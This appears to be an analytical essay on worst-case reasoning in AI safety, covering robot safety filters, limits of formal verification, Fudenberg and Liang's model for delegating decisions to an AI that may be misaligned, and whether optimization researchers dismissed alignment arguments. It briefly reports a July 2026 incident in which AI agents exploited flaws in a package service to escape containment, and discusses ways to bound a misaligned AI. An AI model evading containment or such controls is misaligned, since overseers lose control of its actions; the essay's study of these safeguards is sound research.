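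Suppose a robot stands on a platform that extends 10 metres in either direction, and falling off is the only failure. It can move 1 metre per step, and then a gust of wind can push it. If the gust moves it by at most half a metre, the robot can always step back towards the middle, so every position on the platform is safe. If the gust can move it by 1.5 metres, the robot can lose half a metre per step and eventually be blown off, wherever it starts. The engineer learns from the calculation that the platform is unsuitable for strong winds, but has to find out separately how strong the winds are.

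For more complicated systems, engineers calculate a safety value for each state. It is the smallest margin from failure that the best control can maintain against the worst disturbance, and the safe set contains the states where it is at least zero. A safety filter uses these values to change a robot's intended movement if that movement would take the robot out of the safe set. Oh and colleagues proved that filtering with the exact values keeps the system safe. For a simulated four-legged robot, they trained neural networks to approximate the values, and a learned adversary chose the disturbances. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with their filter, compared with 38% of trials with an older type of filter and 16% with none.

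The proof does not cover errors in the neural networks. Fifty trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 6% under the same conditions. Oh and colleagues describe the bounded disturbances and modelling assumptions as part of the robot's operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers expect it to work, so a collision with a car would be outside that domain unless they had included cars.

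A domain is much harder to write for an AI system with access to computers and people. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world are unlikely because people lack sufficiently accurate models and measurements of that world. He thought proofs would, at best, apply to rough approximations over short periods. Software is easier to verify because its code almost completely describes what it does, though the code still runs on physical machines.

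The specification may be the larger obstacle. An engineer can define falling with a formula for the robot's height, but nobody has a formula for harm in general. The approach proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues does not need one for every use, since developers could start with narrow tasks. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded this approach through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. For a task like balancing an electricity grid, engineers already have models and agreed limits on voltage and frequency. Even a well-specified problem can be far from a complete proof, as the 2026 robot experiment illustrates.

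In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI wanted to keep its agents off the internet, which is a fairly clear specification. A proof that they could not get out would have had to cover the package service's software, where the agents found flaws. Verifying that software would have been a large job, but nobody would have had to predict the agents' plans.

### Limiting what the AI decides

A designer can also limit an AI's decisions without knowing its goal. In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang (2026) model a designer who does not know whether an AI is aligned and shares the designer's goal, or has exactly the opposite goal. Their example is a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others. Each successful treatment is worth 1, each harmful one is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of a group would benefit but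 not which patients. The AI can work that out from additional data, such as medical images.

The designer fixes the number of patients to treat, and the AI selects them. Suppose 400 of 900 patients would benefit, and the payoff is 1 for treating each of them and −1 for treating anyone else. Treating everybody would give 400 − 500 = −100, so without the AI the designer treats nobody and gets 0. If the AI may select 400 patients, an aligned AI selects the 400 who benefit and gets 400, while a misaligned one selects 400 of the 500 who do not and gets −400. With a quota of 100, the two payoffs are 100 and −100. For any quota up to 400, the worst-case loss equals the best-case gain, because the data that identify the patients who benefit also identify the others.

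Fudenberg and Liang prove that this holds for any share of patients who benefit, as long as the data could reveal anything. They plot the best achievable combinations of worst-case and best-case payoff as a frontier, which here is a straight line of slope −1. At one end is the distrust point, where the designer ignores the AI, and at the other is the reliance point, where the AI's quota equals the number of patients who would benefit. The designer should choose distrust if the worst case gets more than half the weight, and reliance if it gets less. Lowering the quota reduces the possible loss and the possible gain by the same amount.

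The trade-off improves if the designer also limits what the AI can learn from the data. Suppose the AI can use the data to identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not to find any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. If it may treat 150 patients, an aligned AI still scores 150. A misaligned AI must treat at least 50 patients who benefit, so the worst case is 50 − 100 = −50. The table shows several such limits, weighting the worst case by 5/8 and the best case by 3/8.

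| Lowest success rate the data can reveal | Patients the AI may treat | Best case | Worst case | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limit) | 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| 1/3 | 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |
| 3/8 | 100 | +100 | −25 | +22 |
| 4/9 (data reveal nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer with these weights does best with a limit of 1/3, where each unit of loss in the worst case brings three units of gain in the best case. The limit is deliberately lopsided, since it lets the AI recognize patients who will clearly benefit from the treatment but not those it will clearly harm. If most people in a group benefit, the designer treats everyone by default and uses the AI to decide whom not to treat, so the limit is lopsided the other way.

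This protection is strongest when about half the group would benefit. In the example, the lowest success rate that the data can reveal is at most the group's average, 4/9. As that rate approaches 4/9, the ratio of gain to loss approaches 9 to 1, though the gains shrink to zero. For a group in which only 10% would benefit, the ratio can never exceed 1.25 to 1. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that a designer who becomes more cautious should first stop relying on the AI for groups in which the share who would benefit is far from 50%.

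The equal exchange also depends on the details of the arrangement. In Fudenberg and Liang's first version, the AI reported success rates, and the designer treated every patient whose reported chance was at least one half. Suppose 40 of 100 patients would benefit, and the data divide the patients into exactly those 40 and the other 60. A misaligned AI can report that two thirds of the 60 would benefit and none of the 40. This matches the known average of 40%, so the designer cannot detect the lie and treats 60 patients who do not benefit. The worst case is −60, while the best is +40. With no limits on the data, the equal exchange held in that version only for groups in which fewer than a third or more than two thirds would benefit. If the number of treatments is fixed, the AI can no longer decide how many patients to treat, and the equal exchange holds for all groups. But if a harmful treatment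 did five times as much harm as a successful one did good, each unit of gain in this example would come with five units of loss, even with a fixed number of treatments.

Fudenberg and Liang describe their model as a form of "ambiguity-set design". Their designer changes the facts by choosing which data to give the AI, whereas the modellers in earlier sections tried to match their sets to the facts. The method therefore works only if the data really do limit what the AI can infer. A capable AI might find a pattern in medical images that nobody knew was there, so the designer cannot determine the limit from what doctors can see. Removing data, or adding enough random noise, would limit what any AI could infer, but doing so while preserving the signs of clear benefit could be difficult. Fudenberg and Liang treat the limits as free choices and leave open how to derive them from actual data.

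The model also has a single round of decisions and only two kinds of AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) allows for partly aligned AI systems. It finds that delegating every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds can be sensible with moderate misalignment if the AI is accurate enough or can do enough things that people cannot. The paper compares expected results, so the designer has to estimate how misaligned the system probably is.

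Fudenberg and Liang's designer doesn't need that estimate, because the worst thing the AI can do is choose the wrong patients, and the resulting loss can be calculated from the payoffs. The model doesn't cover an AI that could also alter the patients' records or the count of treatments. The approach is therefore most promising for decisions that an organization can separate from the system's other possible actions, such as approving loans or ordering inspections. A software agent that can run any program has no obvious equivalent of a treatment quota, so its designers would have to reduce its work to decisions they could count before applying the approach.

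## Did optimization-trained researchers reject safety worst cases for lack of a set?

Alignment researchers were describing worst cases well before 2016, but Liu and colleagues and the economists Fudenberg and Liang proposed their explicit sets only in 2026. One possible reason for the delay is that people trained in optimization heard about an adversary that could do anything, saw that nobody had defined "anything", and decided there was no problem to work on. Nobody has established this. Alignment arguments often lack a set, but that doesn't show why particular people ignored them.

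### What would count as confirmation

A confirming case would be a researcher trained in optimization, control or a neighbouring field who rejected a worst case from the alignment literature and gave the lack of an uncertainty set as the reason. The researcher need not have used that term, since a complaint that the adversary has no budget, or that the assumption excludes nothing, would be enough. The best evidence would be a statement from 2016 to 2022, when alignment arguments were reaching machine learning researchers but chatbots had not yet brought them to public attention. Later recollections would count for less.

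The hypothesis needs evidence that researchers dismissed the danger as well as evidence that they noticed the missing set, because they could notice it and still take the danger seriously. An engineer who can't say how strongly the wind might blow on a new bridge normally concludes that the bridge should not open yet, and an optimization researcher might react to an unbounded AI system in the same way.

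### Steinhardt and the 2021 discussion

Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote his doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, is the closest example. In the December 2021 discussion of worst-case thinking, he objected that somebody has to choose which part of a problem to assume the worst about, which amounts to asking for an uncertainty set.

But Steinhardt did not reject the research. In the same discussion, he said he had tried to win the contest that Brown and colleagues had proposed, which had no formula defining the permitted pictures. He "totally failed" but still thought it was a good use of his time. He was also excited about Redwood's project, although he predicted it would fall short, because he thought the researchers would learn something by trying.

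Four years earlier, in 2017, Steinhardt had replied to Demski's essay explaining quantilizers through an adversary with a limited power to deceive. He said his own work on learning from untrusted data seemed relevant, and that if Demski disagreed, he would like to understand why. In that work, an adversary may have corrupted part of the data, and the size of that part acts as the adversary's budget. Demski agreed that it looked relevant and said he had wanted to think more about untrusted data. So by then a specialist in worst-case statistics and an alignment researcher were already discussing bounded adversaries.

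A remark in Demski's essay also slightly favours the hypothesis. Much of MIRI's work consisted of turning vague philosophical questions into mathematics, and he wrote that this made it hard to tell mathematically skilled people who wanted to help what to do, because most of the difficulty lay in finding a problem statement. These people had not dismissed anything, but the missing specification still made it harder for them to help. The vocabulary may have made matters worse. Demski used "robust optimization" for the whole problem of designing systems that don't go far wrong when their values are slightly wrong, including how to make them transparent and open to correction, whereas a reader from operations research would have expected a min-max problem with an uncertainty set.

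Shlegeris's post, which started the 2021 discussion, suggested replies to critics who call a bad scenario far-fetched. He wrote that a capable system may be searching for that scenario, so the critic has to show that it isn't, or that harmful actions don't exist or are too hard to find. He offered no reply to a critic who asks which actions the system is choosing from. Perhaps he seldom heard that question, although one short post is weak evidence of what others heard. He did prepare an answer for a researcher who assumes the worst only because he wants a general solution, which was that nobody had yet convinced him that the pessimistic assumptions made his problem impossible. Steinhardt thought such assumptions usually did make the problem impossible.

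### Recht's quarrel with optimization

Ben Recht, who works on optimization, control and machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, would be a natural person to object that safety worst cases lack an uncertainty set. A brief search found nothing he wrote on the subject between 2016 and 2022, but it could easily have missed something. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), Recht criticizes AI safety researchers, writing that they seem to think the way to get safe AI is to spend billions of dollars building a superintelligent one.

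Recht's main argument is about optimal control, the theory of choosing a sequence of actions that minimizes a total cost. Problems with more than a modest number of stages are too hard to solve exactly. If the measurements are also uncertain, the problem is at best PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving such problems. He concludes that a supposed superintelligent optimizer would not really be solving optimization problems, and that what it was doing would be "anyone's guess".

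This objection to the adversary's powers is a fair point against treating a misaligned system as omnipotent. But a system does not need exact solutions to be dangerous, just as Deep Blue did not need to solve chess to beat the world champion.

Recht adds that optimal solutions can be fragile. His example is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear dynamics and squared costs. It tolerates fairly large errors in the model when it can measure the system's state exactly, but the control theorist John Doyle showed that this tolerance can vanish when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. PILOT4 is a similar case, since tiny errors in the coefficients ruined an exact optimum. But Recht does not conclude that designers should specify an uncertainty set. He thinks that building robustness into the formulation has drawbacks of its own,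 and that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programs. Someone who holds that view would probably not change his mind about safety worst cases just because they came with a set.

Another of Recht's remarks comes closer to a complaint about a missing specification. *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, a review of his book *The Irrational Decision*, quotes him as writing that once people can't agree on a cost function, it is unclear what they gain from optimization. A town choosing between a playground and a fire station is in this position. In the notation of the robust problem, it lacks the loss function f rather than the set U. Harm from an AI system has no agreed definition either, so the point could extend to safety, but Recht was writing about politics.

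The review also describes how Daphne Koller found effective ways to simplify poker so that computers could come nearer to solving it, and later gave up game theory. When she modeled people in complex systems, treating their decisions as random got her 90% of the way to a solution, and understanding the many sources of uncertainty mattered more than strategy. Koller was not talking about AI risk, but a researcher with her experience might doubt that an AI system would behave like an opponent at all. That doubt would not depend on whether the opponent's options form a set.

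There is no known statement from 2016 to 2022 in which a robust-optimization specialist rejects alignment worst cases for lack of an uncertainty set. People seldom write down why they ignored an argument, so interviews are a more promising source than published essays. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed AI researchers about arguments for risk from advanced AI and published some of the transcripts. Someone could record each researcher's first objection and check whether people trained in optimization or control asked for a specification more often than the others.

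### Dietterich's known and unknown unknowns

Indirect evidence is easier to find. In 2016 Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, gave the presidential address to AAAI, a leading association of AI researchers. The printed version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), separates known unknowns, the uncertainties that a model represents explicitly, from unknown unknowns, which the model leaves out. It lists four ways of dealing with each.

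Dietterich puts robust optimization first among the methods for known unknowns. He recommends giving the adversary a budget, as Bertsimas and Sim did, and solving the problem for several budgets to see how much performance the designer gives up for each increase in protection.

He shows that the same kind of adversary is implicit in two other familiar techniques. Machine learning researchers often penalize large coefficients to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. For the linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, this penalty is equivalent to protecting the model against an adversary that can move the training examples by a limited total distance. As with the KL penalty, many researchers had been using an uncertainty set without writing one down.

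The other technique is to maximize the average result over the worst outcomes, say the worst 10%. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss. The average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes is then 10, because the loss of 100 makes up a tenth of them. The expected loss is also 10 under an adversary that can multiply any probability by up to 10, since it can raise the chance of the loss to 10%. But as in a KL ball, an event with a nominal probability of zero stays at zero, so Dietterich is right to place the technique under known unknowns.

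He gives two reasons why designers cannot simply complete the model. First, nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to work. For example, a car starts only if it has fuel, a charged battery and no potato in the tail pipe. Second, a model with many more parts would need far more training data.

For unknown unknowns, Dietterich recommends detecting when a model has failed, learning what causes what, combining several methods, and expanding the model. None of these uses a min-max problem, and he admits that detection was weak. His group had trained a program to recognize 54 kinds of stream insect. It had to assign every picture to one of those kinds, so it labelled leaves and twigs as insects. When the researchers let it reject pictures it was unsure about, it wrongly rejected about 20% of the familiar insects and wrongly accepted about 20% of the unfamiliar objects. In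 a similar test with letters of the alphabet, the program had to reject half of the familiar letters to miss fewer than 5% of the unfamiliar ones.

Combining methods worked better in Dietterich's example of SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers for logic problems. It solved 92% of the problems in a benchmark within the time limit, while the best single solver solved 80%. SATzilla did not need to represent its uncertainty about which solver would work, but it can check whether a proposed solution is correct, which in effect gives it a failure predicate. Dietterich points out that combinations of machine learning models have no such check.

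The address shows that a prominent AI researcher recognized the limits of robust optimization and still considered the problems beyond them meaningful. He said that AI had entered "the period of the Unknown Unknowns" and called for more research on them. He also treated the lack of strong robustness guarantees as a reason for caution, and opposed putting autonomous weapons on the battlefield until someone could provide them.

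However, his unknown unknowns come from ignorance, and nothing in his examples is working against the designer. He lists misspecified goals, such as telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as soon as possible, among the things a high-stakes system must withstand, but then concentrates on errors and gaps in models. We therefore can't infer from the address what he thought of a misaligned optimizer.

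Dietterich (2024) returned to the subject in a conference talk, *AI in Open Worlds*. He drew four nested regions: the situations a task requires, those a system can represent, those its designer knows about, and all possible situations, a space he called "presumably unbounded". Conventional safety engineering defines a domain of operation, lists the known hazards, adds a margin around each one and optimizes within the margins. He said the resulting designs are robust to known hazards but fragile to new ones, because optimizing for cost or weight pushes them towards the edge of what is safe.

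Detection had improved in the meantime, but not enough. One experiment trained a network on 80 classes of pictures and tested whether several detectors could detect pictures from 20 others. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, two general-purpose detectors scored 0.51 and 0.44, and the best simple method scored 0.72. That method checks for missing familiar features, so it would accept an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant. An adversary could presumably avoid detection by keeping everything familiar and adding the harmful part.

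Dietterich thought that large models trained on very broad data had made the represented region nearly as large as the known one, but that the possible region was still larger than both. His remedies included looking for near misses and having organizations expect unobserved failures and practise adapting to them. The talk's one-line recap of his 2016 address lists robust optimization for "known and unknown model failures". This blurs the earlier division, but one phrase on a slide is too little evidence that he had changed his view.

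### Operations research takes up AI safety

Since 2022, specialists in robust optimization have written directly about the safety of AI systems. In *Assured Autonomy* (2026), Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue that AI systems that place orders or control power grids need more formal structure as they gain freedom to act. They formulate safety as a distributionally robust optimization problem in which an adversary picks from "a credible ambiguity set".

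They write that worst-case reasoning "becomes engineering only when the adversary is computable". This is the closest any of these specialists come to stating the hypothesis, since it implies that reasoning about an adversary nobody can compute is not yet engineering. But they use the remark to recommend a method, not to criticize the alignment literature. The method trains a generative model to turn ordinary scenarios into damaging ones, so the search covers a continuous family of distributions rather than a list of handwritten tests.

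The procedure they recommend requires a designer to know a lot in advance. The designer defines the loss and the rules the system may never break, identifies plausible kinds of change, chooses how to measure distance between distributions, and calibrates the size of the set on past periods of operational stress. A port or a hospital has records of such periods, but there are few records of a system pursuing its own goal against its operators, and none of a superintelligent system doing so.

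The adversary in Dai and colleagues' problem is also different. It represents nature, outside attackers or changing conditions, while the designer chooses the AI system's decision rule. With a misaligned optimizer, the system itself would do the maximizing. Elsewhere, Dai and colleagues recommend rules that limit what groups of interacting agents can do, which would also help against a misaligned system, but their formula does not include such a system.

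Dai and colleagues claim in their abstract that worst-case evaluation makes "unmodeled risks part of the design". Dietterich's division is more careful, since a calculation over a set covers only what somebody put in the set. Dai and colleagues concede that every autonomous system meets conditions outside those it was tested for. When warning signals cross a threshold, their system is allowed fewer kinds of action. If the trouble persists, it returns to a conservative policy, and under sustained high risk a person has to approve its decisions.

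Their reaction to a missing bound is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. They quote the engineer Missy Cummings, who calls generative AI "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems", and add that giving a generative model control increases the danger of catastrophe when people cannot model, bound and monitor its rare failures. Like the bridge engineer, they treat an unbounded failure as a reason not to rely on the system. They were writing about today's systems in supply chains and hospitals, though, and might respond differently to a claim about systems that do not exist yet.

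### Safety problems that the field accepted

Machine learning researchers took some safety problems seriously even though the problems came without an uncertainty set. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues described accidents that a cleaning robot might cause and sorted them into five research problems. One was distribution shift, where a system meets situations that differ from its training data. They discussed what a designer could do under various assumptions, including partly specified models, without requiring the new distribution to lie within a given distance of the old one. Researchers widely took up the paper, and they were already familiar with distribution shift.

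This evidence counts against the idea that researchers needed a bounded set before they would listen. But the paper was mostly about accidents, and it focused on problems that people could study with existing methods. Someone who believes the hypothesis could reply that researchers listened because the paper left out the unbounded adversary.

Robustness researchers also received money from the safety community early on. Dietterich thanks the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, for a 2015 grant that partly supported his address, along with two grants from the US National Science Foundation. So at least one senior researcher was willing to accept such funding, but a single grant does not show how common that was.

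Years of work with bounded adversaries also evidently did not put Aleksander Mądry or Zico Kolter off safety. Mądry, whose group turned adversarial training into a min-max problem, led OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities, from 2023 to 2024. Kolter, who had worked on provable defenses against small changes to images, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. But both moves came after 2022, and researchers who heard the arguments and did not pursue safety work have no career change to observe. Neither job requires accepting the argument about an unbounded adversary.

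### Other reasons to be unpersuaded

Researchers might have ignored alignment worst cases for reasons unrelated to uncertainty sets. Under each explanation, something different would have changed their minds.

| Explanation | What would have changed their minds | Signs that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Missing set | A specified set, even for weak systems | Steinhardt's objection; the formulation chosen by Dai and colleagues |
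| Doubts about capability or timelines | More capable systems, with or without a set | Dietterich's low opinion of existing systems |
| Lack of experiments | Failures that people could reproduce | Demski's remarks on testing; Steinhardt's preference for assumptions based on experiments |
| Benchmark culture | A shared test that gives a score | The popularity of the small-change problem |
| Distrust of the people making the argument | The same argument from a trusted source | Recht's remarks on AI safety researchers |

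Doubts about AI's capabilities probably mattered a good deal before 2022. Dietterich told his audience that AI systems failed mainly because they had "a model of almost nothing". A listener who agreed would have had little reason to worry about a system clever enough to find strategies that people could not list, whether or not anyone had defined its options.

Alignment researchers themselves recognized the lack of experiments as a problem. Demski wrote in 2017 that many of their concerns, such as self-modifying systems, barely appear or look easy to solve until a system is superintelligent. One reader of his essay had looked for a good collection of safety mathematics with clear short-term uses, or of practical problems in current systems, and found none.

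Benchmark culture is hard to separate from the missing set as an explanation, because a benchmark usually needs both a set of permitted inputs and a failure predicate. The small-change problem had both, so its popularity fits either explanation. Demski thought that AI research had gained a great deal when high scores replaced personal taste as the measure of progress, though he saw that scores also encourage tricks that give little insight. The review of Recht's book says that teams usually compete on the same data at the same task, such as telling cats from dogs, and that this favours problems with clear outcomes and good data. An argument about a system nobody had built would have had no place in such a competition.

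Benchmark culture should have mattered less to people trained in control theory. According to Recht, AI researchers try things and fix faults as they appear, while control theorists think that the way to safety "is always more math". If any group objected to missing specifications, it was probably the control theorists, so interviews to test the hypothesis should include them.

There is clearer evidence of distrust, but it is recent. Recht's remark about spending billions on a superintelligent AI criticizes the people as much as their reasoning. The review of his book accuses a broader group, AI rationalists, of starting from "ridiculous premises" and reasoning their way to ridiculous results. Because that charge concerns whether the premises are true, a precisely stated uncertainty set would not answer it if the critic still thought the adversary was imaginary.

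Most of these conditions have changed at about the same time since 2022, so the greater interest in AI safety cannot show which of them had been holding people back. Systems are far more capable, incidents such as the one in July 2026 have given people real failures to study, and several papers now supply uncertainty sets. Dai and colleagues give one clue. They say the problem became urgent as AI systems began to act in the world rather than only give advice, and robust optimization was the tool they already had.

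The best-known survey from the period can't separate the explanations. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a system optimizing an incomplete objective will often push the variables left out of it to extreme values. Respondents rated how important the problem was, how valuable it was to work on at the time, and how hard it was compared with other problems in AI. Someone who thought the problem had not been properly stated could have given the same low rating as someone who expected no dangerous system for a century. Telling them apart would require asking people why they were unconvinced, and then whether a precise account of what the system could do would make them reconsider.
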